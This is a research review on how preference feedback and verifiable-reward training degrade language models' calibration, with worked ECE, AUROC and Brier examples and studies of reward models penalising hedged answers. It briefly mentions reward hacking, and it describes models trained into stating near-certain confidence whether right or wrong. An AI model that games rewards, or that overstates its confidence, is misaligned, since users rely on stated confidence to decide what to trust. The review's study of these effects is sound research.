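# Loss of calibration in language models under preference feedback and outcome rewards

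## Calibration and the two kinds of training

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes text by sampling from those probabilities. The model is calibrated when its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. People who cannot check an answer have to rely on the confidence given with it. If a third of the answers marked "95% sure" are wrong, the model misleads these people about how far to trust those answers, even if its overall accuracy is good.

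Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) that models trained only to predict text are often well calibrated. The assistants people use have gone through further training, and two kinds of it can make calibration worse. One uses judgments, by people or by other models, of which of two answers is better. The other uses a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. The two kinds may affect calibration differently and need different fixes, and many current models have been through both.

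### Measuring the match

Take 100 answers from one model. It gives 60 of them with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The first group is overconfident by 15 points, the second underconfident by 10. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the two gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

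The absolute values keep the two errors from partly cancelling. Without them, the gap here would be only 5 points, between an average confidence of 74% and an overall accuracy of 69%. With real data, the confidences rarely fall into two groups, so researchers sort them into bins first. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, use ten bins, while *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version of ECE that needs none. The result depends somewhat on this choice, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

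Suppose instead that the model had given all 100 answers 69% confidence. Its ECE would be zero, as it is for any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*). But nobody could use that confidence to find the 31 wrong answers. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half, so constant confidence scores exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. The original two-group example scores only 0.58, since about half of its pairs are ties.

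AUROC has the opposite limitation, because it depends only on how the confidences are ranked. If a model gave 95% confidence to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be about 0.30.

The Brier score responds to both failings. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected penalty works out to

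p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part does not depend on the reported probability q. The second is zero only when q equals the true probability p, so reporting p gives the best expected score. A scoring formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

| Confidence on the same 100 answers, 69 of them right | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers (45 right), 50% on 40 answers (24 right) | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.226 |
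| The same two groups, relabelled 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |
| 69% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.226 |

Relabelling the two groups removes all of the calibration error without changing AUROC, which stays the same under any relabelling that keeps the order. A rise in ECE is therefore less serious than a fall in AUROC, because someone with enough checked answers can often correct it by relabelling the confidence values. When AUROC falls, the confidence values have lost information that relabelling cannot restore. The top and bottom rows have identical Brier scores, so the Brier score alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

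### Three readings of confidence, and abstention

All of this presupposes a number to call the model's confidence, and there are several ways to get one.

*Token-probability confidence* is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is the confidence in answer B. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the probability of an answer is spread over all its possible wordings. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence.

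*Sampling confidence* measures how often a model gives the same answer, however it is worded. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If nine out of ten replies mean "Paris", the confidence is 90%. The method requires many generations per question, and its scale is coarse, since ten samples can only give confidence in steps of ten percentage points.

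*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model reports in its own answer, as a number or in words. Hedging with phrases such as "I think" or "possibly" is an informal version of it. Wang and colleagues note that obtaining stated confidence takes a single generation and no access to the model's internals, so it is the measure that ordinary users see.

Different measures of a model's confidence can disagree about the same answer. A model may answer "Paris" in six out of ten samples and write "99% confident" each time. A claim that training harmed calibration is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure. The measures also differ in scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares stated confidence and sample agreement by AUROC alone, on the grounds that stated numbers are often badly scaled and sample agreement is coarse.

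Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. It is a behaviour, not a measure of confidence, though a model can use a confidence measure to decide when to abstain, answering only above some threshold. How well this works depends mostly on how well the measure ranks right answers above wrong ones. But training can change how readily a model abstains while its token probabilities stay informative, so abstention rates are weak evidence about the other three.

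### What goes in and what comes out at each stage

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 model families show the usual order of the two kinds of training.

Language models are first pretrained on large amounts of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific documents, code and other text. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule.

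Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same training signal to new data, which consists of prompts paired with responses worth imitating. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used about 939,000 prompts in *Tülu 3*. The reasoning variant of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million examples, with long reasoning written out by other models.

Preference tuning uses a pair of responses to each prompt instead of a single good one. For Tülu 3, four models answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one. The smallest Tülu 3 model trained on about 271,000 such pairs. The preference is relative, so both answers in a pair may be right or both may be wrong.

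Some preference data are made without a judge comparing the answers. For the reasoning variant of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's answers would be better on the whole. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines Olmo 3 preference data containing 125,000 pairs of this sort and another 125,000 that a GPT model judged.

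Outcome-reward training comes last in this order. Lambert and colleagues named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It uses prompts whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers or instructions like "write exactly three paragraphs". The model writes a response, a program checks it, and the whole response receives a single reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The standard reward does not grade the reasoning or any confidence the model states. This label, too, can cover a mix of scoring methods. In the corresponding stage of Olmo 3, programs check the mathematics, code and instruction-following, but a language model scores the general chat answers between 0 and 1.

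The order of the two kinds of training varies, so either may come last before release. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how training for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 alternates between imitation and reinforcement learning, ending with a more general round of reinforcement learning. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) puts reasoning and code first and a short round of preference-based training last. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the same order on the grounds that the preference reward is the most exposed to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well.

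### The common objective

For all their differences, the two kinds of training can share one objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its usual form:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives, and it is zero when nothing has changed. A larger β penalizes this movement more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

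The best possible solution has a simple form. For each answer y to a given question,

P_new(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the old probability of each answer, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale. Suppose the reference model gives right answers 60% of the time and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. With β = 0.5, right answers gain a factor of e², about 7.4, and their share rises to 92%. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and wrong answers all but disappear.

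When two answers receive equal reward, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. This is true of any two correct answers under a pass-or-fail check. A judge usually rewards them differently, so preference training can shift probability among equally correct answers, for example towards the better written one. Neither training objective contains a term for how well confidence matches accuracy, so any change in calibration is a side effect.

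The formula describes the optimum, but actual training may stop well short of it or never move toward it. Ettinger and colleagues drop the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning, as has become common, to allow freer updates. With β at zero, every way of spreading probability over the top-scoring answers is equally good, so the one the model learns depends on the starting point and the algorithm.

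### Source of feedback and algorithm

When the reward comes from a judge, developers often first train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. They fit it to pairs of answers the judge has compared, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer the judge will prefer. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Only differences matter, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. A checker needs no reward model, and a reward of 1 from it means that the answer passed.

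Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can work with either kind of reward. In both, the model writes answers, and training raises the probability of those that score above a baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. Both methods limit the size of each update. PPO gets the baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass is 0.75 above the baseline and a failure is 0.25 below it. The original version of GRPO then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the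 average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward, which equals β times the logarithm of P_new/P_ref, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a question. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the model's own probabilities can replace a separate reward model. Training adjusts these probabilities to predict which answer in each pair was preferred. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, most strongly where the implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order. The basic version doesn't require sampling new answers during training.

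DPO needs pairs, but a judge does not have to supply them. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, sampled many solutions to each mathematics problem and paired solutions that reached the correct final answer with solutions that did not. With an extra term that rewards the winning solution's probability directly, four rounds raised a Llama 2 model from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the other direction, PPO made its name in language models with human judgments, in the pipeline of OpenAI's InstructGPT that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the standard one, yet *OLMo-Detect* (2026) records PPO with a rule-based checker in the training of OLMo 2. All four combinations exist:

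| Source of feedback | DPO | PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Tülu 3, preference stage: pairs from GPT-4o's ratings | InstructGPT: human rankings, a reward model, then PPO |
| Checker | Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization: correct against incorrect solutions | DeepSeek-R1: GRPO with a check of the final answer |

Much of the evidence on calibration compares the top left of this table with the bottom right, and so changes the source and the algorithm together. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies them separately. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both DPO and GRPO, using a reward model on everyday requests and a checker on mathematics. It also varies whether DPO learns from answers sampled once at the start or from fresh ones at every step, and this mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On the benchmark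 Math500, DPO reached 53.7% with old answers and 58.7% with fresh ones, against 58.1% for GRPO. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares responses to everyday requests, DPO's win rate was 53.2% with old answers and 83.1% with fresh ones, against 75.2% for GRPO. These results measure accuracy and win rates, and calibration could behave differently. But a study that compares ordinary DPO on judged pairs with GRPO using a checker changes all three factors at once, and any of them could cause a difference in calibration between the two models.

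## Why raters and reward models favour confident answers

Preference training reinforces the kinds of answers that judges choose. If judges tend to pick the more confident-sounding of two equally good answers, training will teach the model to sound confident whether or not it has good reason to be. Researchers first measured this bias in human raters, then looked for it in the reward models trained on raters' choices and in the language models that now often replace raters.

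### What raters miss in an assertive answer

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, and varied the tone by adding an instruction about style. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic. Another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the errors in each output. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

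| Tone requested | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the authors' count, the assertive outputs contained the most factual errors, yet the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the authors' figure for the uncertain outputs, but less than a tenth of it for the assertive ones. The uncertain outputs probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The tone may also have influenced the authors' own judgments, but a gap of 22 percentage points is hard to attribute to that.

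The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs. At the median hourly earnings, that works out at under three minutes to check two texts for seven types of error. Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators under such conditions take shortcuts and judge by properties they can see at a glance. Two other results from the paper are consistent with this. Raters agreed closely on whether an output refused the request (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether it had factual errors (0.64). They also marked outputs as less factual when these had been written for a different request, although that has no bearing on whether the statements in them are true.

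Relying on tone can be reasonable. If confident speakers are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 60%, someone who cannot check their answers should believe the confident speaker. The inference fails when something other than knowledge sets the tone, as the hidden instruction did here. Preference training can cause the same failure by rewarding a confident tone directly.

If raters favour confident answers because they cannot or do not check them, the bias should shrink when checking is easy. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges received a reference answer and decided whether a model's answer was correct. Their accuracy was 87.3% both on plain answers and on answers with phrases of certainty added, and 87.0% on answers with hedges added. With only 100 answers and three judges for each version, the test could have missed a modest bias, but not one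 as large as the bias in the table above.

Hosking and colleagues had separate groups rate overall quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. This could be because assertiveness raises the quality rating or because good answers sound more assertive. Outputs from models instructed to sound uncertain got the lowest quality ratings, but that instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered ratings more than any other error did. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an assertive tone makes raters miss errors, but weaker evidence that they reward assertiveness for its own sake.

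### Liking confidence and punishing doubt

A rater who picks "I'm certain it's Paris" over "I think it's Paris" may like the certainty or dislike the doubt. Comparing each answer with the plain statement "It's Paris" shows which. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for a reward model and the preference data used to train it.

Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score questions about capital cities paired with openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with certainty markers 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. A simple preference for confidence would have given statements with certainty markers the highest average. If the scores follow the usual scale for reward models, the averages imply that a plain statement would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time and one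 with a certainty marker about 96% of the time.

The preference data show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Certainty markers were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with certainty markers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

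These counts come from existing data in which the answers differed in content as well as wording. Writers hedge more when they know less, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. The reward-model test avoids this problem by changing only the phrase. That is also one reason its gaps are so much larger, since little else could affect the score.

Plain statements may do best because readers already take them as confident, so adding "I'm certain" changes little. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of an assistant's answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain answers as often as on answers with certainty markers, nearly 90% of the time. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. The effect of a hedge depends partly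 on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that bilingual speakers were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is routine, than in English. The penalty for hedging in preference data may therefore vary with the language of the raters, although both experiments measured reliance rather than preference.

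The right remedy depends on whether raters like confidence or punish doubt. If raters liked confidence, developers could strip words such as "definitely" from answers before anyone compared them. If raters punish doubt, stripping those words achieves nothing, because the plain answers that win do not contain them. Developers then have to stop a justified "I think" from losing the comparison, for example by training the annotators or adding preferred answers that hedge. Rewarding hedging in general is not enough, since hedging every answer is as uninformative as hedging none. The symptoms would also differ. A penalty on doubt would teach a model to stop mentioning its doubts, but not necessarily to keep declaring its certainty.

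### Confidence scores on identical answers

Numerical confidence scores allow a cleaner test than confident wording, because researchers can attach any score to any answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the responses.

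| Condition | First response | Second response | What the reward models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | Better | Worse | Mostly the better response |
| Reversed scores | Better, low score | Worse, high score | The worse response much more often than before |
| Better response twice | High score | Low score | The high score |
| Worse response twice | High score | Low score | The high score |

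Leng and colleagues mainly tested ArmoRM, a reward model built for PPO, and a Tülu 2 model trained with DPO, whose own probabilities imply a reward. The other reward models they tried also favoured confident answers, to varying degrees. The preference weakened but persisted when they removed the instruction explaining the scores.

Favouring high confidence in the third condition is not evidence of a fault, since good answers deserve high confidence. The fourth condition is more informative. Suppose typical high and low confidence levels are 85% and 15%, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. Under the Brier score, 85% is the better report only if (0.85 − p)² is smaller than (0.15 − p)², which happens when p is above one half. A reward model that scored confidence properly would therefore favour 15% on answers that are probably wrong.

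However, a response that RewardBench labels worse is not always wrong. One rejected response is a serviceable paragraph on how to clean a car, and it is unclear how much confidence it deserves. The instruction also asked for confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness", so a score of 2 may look like an admission that the response is poor. A preference for a high score on a rejected response is therefore not always clearly an error, but this does not explain why the reward models favoured high scores on good and bad responses alike.

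Reward models probably did not learn to prefer high confidence scores directly from human raters. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no such scores, so raters rarely had the chance to choose an answer scored 9 over one scored 2. The models may have extended a penalty for hedged wording to low numbers, or picked up the association in pretraining. The experiment also doesn't show whether they reward high scores or penalise low ones, because no condition compares an answer with a score to the same answer without one.

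### Language models as judges

Developers now often collect preferences by prompting a language model to judge the answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, the source of the small human test above, mainly examines such judges. GPT-4o inserted common phrases of certainty or doubt into existing answers without changing their content, and human annotators corrected the results. Five models then judged whether each answer was correct, given a reference answer. The table gives the share of correct answers originally written by GPT-4 that each judge accepted.

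| Judge | Plain | With certainty marker | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Four of the five judges ranked plain wording first, certainty markers second and hedges last, as the OpenAssistant reward model did. An inability to check answers cannot explain this ranking, because the judges had the same kind of help that made the human judges nearly indifferent to tone. Some of the inserted hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", come close to declining to answer, and a strict judge might have a defensible reason to reject those.

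As a judge, GPT-4-turbo was more lenient towards hedged answers, accepting more of both the right and the wrong ones. But when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, hedging the right one lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 86.3%. The same change lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than chance.

A penalty for hedging can reverse which of two models a judge prefers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers in the same study cut its win rate to 22.8%. A bias against hedging can therefore enter preference data even without human raters. This may have happened with Tülu 3, although its judge, GPT-4o, was also rating honesty, which could have made the penalty smaller.

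### Newer reward models and judges

The models in all of these tests are now old. Two papers from March 2026 test later ones, and at first sight they disagree.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. A language model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer sounded more assertive and the better one less so, and a second model removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. After the rewriting, GPT-3.5-turbo misjudged 35.3% of the pairs it had originally judged correctly, and Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to judge, misjudged 68.4%. Later general-purpose models misjudged far fewer, with 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2 and 10.3% for o4-mini.

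Reward models improved as well. An earlier Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B changed 21.6% of its correct choices. Its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2, changed only 6.3%. It has the same base model but was trained on a larger, more carefully filtered set of preference data. This is decent evidence that the preference data matter, though other parts of the training may have changed too. The 6.3% may still overstate the bias, because rewriting an answer also flips some choices at random. Across the nine biases tested on this reward model, 288 choices went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance.

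Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a worse result with some of the same reward models. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions of knowledge and reasoning. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%.

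The two papers' findings may be compatible, because favouring confidence is different from penalising doubt. Zhou, Huang and colleagues mostly tested whether assertive wording makes an answer more attractive. Their illustration pairs a plain right answer with a wrong one that begins "Undoubtedly". Fein and colleagues tested an explicit admission of doubt. On this reading, newer reward models have largely learned to ignore "undoubtedly" but still mark down "I'm not entirely sure". However, the answers also differed in length. A hedge makes up much of a one-line answer and very little of a long response, so the same penalty per phrase would change more choices in Fein and colleagues' test. Testing both kinds of wording on the same answers would show whether the wording or the length explains the difference.

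Fein and colleagues also updated the test with confidence scores, using the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each right answer, they recorded which label the reward model scored highest and whether it ranked that answer first among the options. The rank correlation between the two (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.35 for Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Skywork models built on Qwen3, and practically zero for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested two years earlier. So the best of the newer models favour high confidence somewhat more on questions they can answer, which would not happen if they preferred high scores equally on every question.

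*BiasReducer* (September 2026) still lists hedging among the reward-model biases that need correcting, and defines it as a preference for or against cautious language. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty for hedging to the annotators. That account fits the OpenAssistant model and its data, and the Skywork comparison supports it indirectly. It fits less well with the model judges, which marked down hedged answers even when they had the correct answer, whereas people in that situation barely did. Better human raters alone would probably not remove the bias from preference data that language models produce.

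## What preference training does to a model's confidence

Preference training can distort a model's confidence in two ways. First, because judges favor answers that sound confident, the model learns to sound sure. Second, training can push nearly all of the model's probability onto the answer that judges prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly and do not care how confident it sounds. The first effect appears in stated confidence and hedging, and the second in token probabilities and confidence measured by sampling. A study that uses only one measure can therefore miss one of the effects.

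### A bonus for sounding sure

Suppose a reward model adds a bonus b to every answer that states high confidence, whether or not the answer is right. At the optimum of the usual training objective, the odds that the model states high rather than low confidence in any given answer then grow by a factor of

exp(b / β)

This factor is the same for right and wrong answers. Take a model that states high confidence in 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and train it with β = 0.1:

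| Bonus b | High confidence in right answers | High confidence in wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 83% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 0.50 |

Suppose training gives a model the same bonus for stating high confidence whether its answer is right or wrong. As the bonus grows, the shares of right and wrong answers stated with high confidence both approach 100%, and the gap between them closes. The model then states high confidence almost every time, and relabelling its confidence levels cannot restore the difference.

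The bonus acts only on answers that the model writes during training. If none of them states a confidence, the reward model never scores one, so any change in stated confidence must carry over from something related, such as the penalty on hedged wording.

### Stated confidence before and after training

After finding the bias towards high scores in reward models, Leng and colleagues looked for its effect on the models trained with them. They asked four released models to answer multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two were versions of Llama-3-8B, one after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one after PPO. The others were Tulu-2-7B and its DPO version. In both pairs, the preference-trained model gave mostly high scores, while the other spread its scores over a wider range. The shift is not specific to PPO, since it also appeared with DPO.

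Higher confidence is a fault only if accuracy does not rise with it. Leng and colleagues therefore trained models and tested them on six datasets, both with direct answers and with reasoning first, for 12 comparisons per model. Their results only weakly support their conclusion that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. For Llama-3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, it fell from 0.21 to 0.17 while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in 8 of 12, but always by less than 0.02. A DPO version of Mistral-7B had higher ECE than its SFT version in six comparisons and lower in the other six.

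Another of their training runs gives clearer evidence. It used the same algorithm and reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, which the reward model could then reward. In a separate test, the reward model used for Llama preferred high confidence scores on 94% of the rejected responses. The table averages the 12 Llama comparisons. An overconfident model's ECE is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy estimates its average confidence.

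| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 55% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 94% |
| After ordinary PPO | 59% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 95% |
| After PPO with requests for confidence | 59% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 99% |

Ordinary PPO barely changed stated confidence, and ECE fell because the model got more questions right. When the training prompts asked for confidence, stated confidence rose almost to the maximum and AUROC fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In three of them, accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1 and AUROC is exactly 0.5, as would happen if the model had answered "10 out of 10" every time. The formula predicts this result for a large bonus.

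The same change to the prompts had no consistent effect on Mistral-7B, which was trained with a different reward model. The size of the effect probably depends on how strongly the reward model favours high scores, and the amount of training may matter too. Judging by its name, the released Llama model with the bunched scores was trained on 100,000 prompts, whereas Leng and colleagues used about 20,000.

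### How a narrow preference becomes near-certainty

The second effect can occur even when the reward model represents its raters perfectly. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.41/β). With β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5¹⁰, about 58. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, A ends up with a probability of 58/59, or about 98%. In general, if a share p of raters prefers A,

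new odds of A = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The table gives the final probability of A for equal starting odds.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% | 100% |

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They put more weight on another cause, the reference model's starting odds. Even with β = 1, the trained model matches the raters only if the reference model gave both answers the same probability. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives B nine times the probability of A, the new odds of A are 1.5/9, a probability of 14%. Such lopsided starting odds seem to be common. When they sampled two responses to the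 same prompt from Llama-2-7B, one was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect this is due to differences in length, because each additional token multiplies the probability of a response by a number below 1.

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum, but its data can make the collapse worse. A typical dataset records only one verdict for each pair, so it leaves out the 60% preference rate. DPO therefore trains on that pair as if judges always preferred the winner, and its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two probabilities grows. Only limits on training, or conflicting verdicts on similar pairs, stop the gap from growing.

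Whether collapse harms calibration depends on why the raters disagreed. If they split 60–40 over whether to recommend tea or coffee, neither answer is wrong, so the model loses variety but its confidence can't be miscalibrated. If they split over a fact, and the majority is right in 60% of such cases, a model that gives the majority's answer 98% probability is overconfident by 38 percentage points.

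In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that collapse spreads from the training pairs to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They tested three DPO-trained models, built on Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral, on questions of general, medical and scientific knowledge. The models had an accuracy of 62–63% and an ECE between 0.16 and 0.20. These values are not typical of DPO, because the researchers chose the models for their poor calibration and found that the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated. Other stages of training may also have contributed to the errors. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training one model with several values of β and checking whether ECE rises as β falls.

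### Early evidence from token probabilities

Researchers had noticed that preference training damages token probabilities before anyone used the term preference collapse. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied pretrained models and found the largest ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also briefly tested a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and it looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward.

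Setting the model's temperature to 2.5 then largely repaired its calibration on three different evaluations. The temperature, T, divides the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. This is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. In the example of the two answers, training had raised the odds of A to the tenth power. A temperature of 10 would take the tenth root of those odds and bring A back from 98% to 60%.

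A single temperature can correct a model's confidence across evaluations only if training has raised the odds between options to a similar power in each one. Adjusting the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks the options, so its success suggests that the model still had much of the information needed for good confidence, but that training had made its probabilities too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

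Later results partly support this warning. Xiao, Hou and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each of their three DPO models, which removed 42% to 60% of the ECE on questions like those used for fitting. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token because the size of the shift varies.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the problem widely known. It showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after post-training. But post-training includes every step after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison cannot show which step reduced calibration. Comparing a preference-trained model with pretrained ones has the same limitation.

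Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured how each training step affected LLaMA-7B's calibration. Fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated, worsened its calibration. They then trained it with three passes of PPO, using a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings, and found no significant further rise in ECE on next-word prediction, factual recall or multiple-choice questions.

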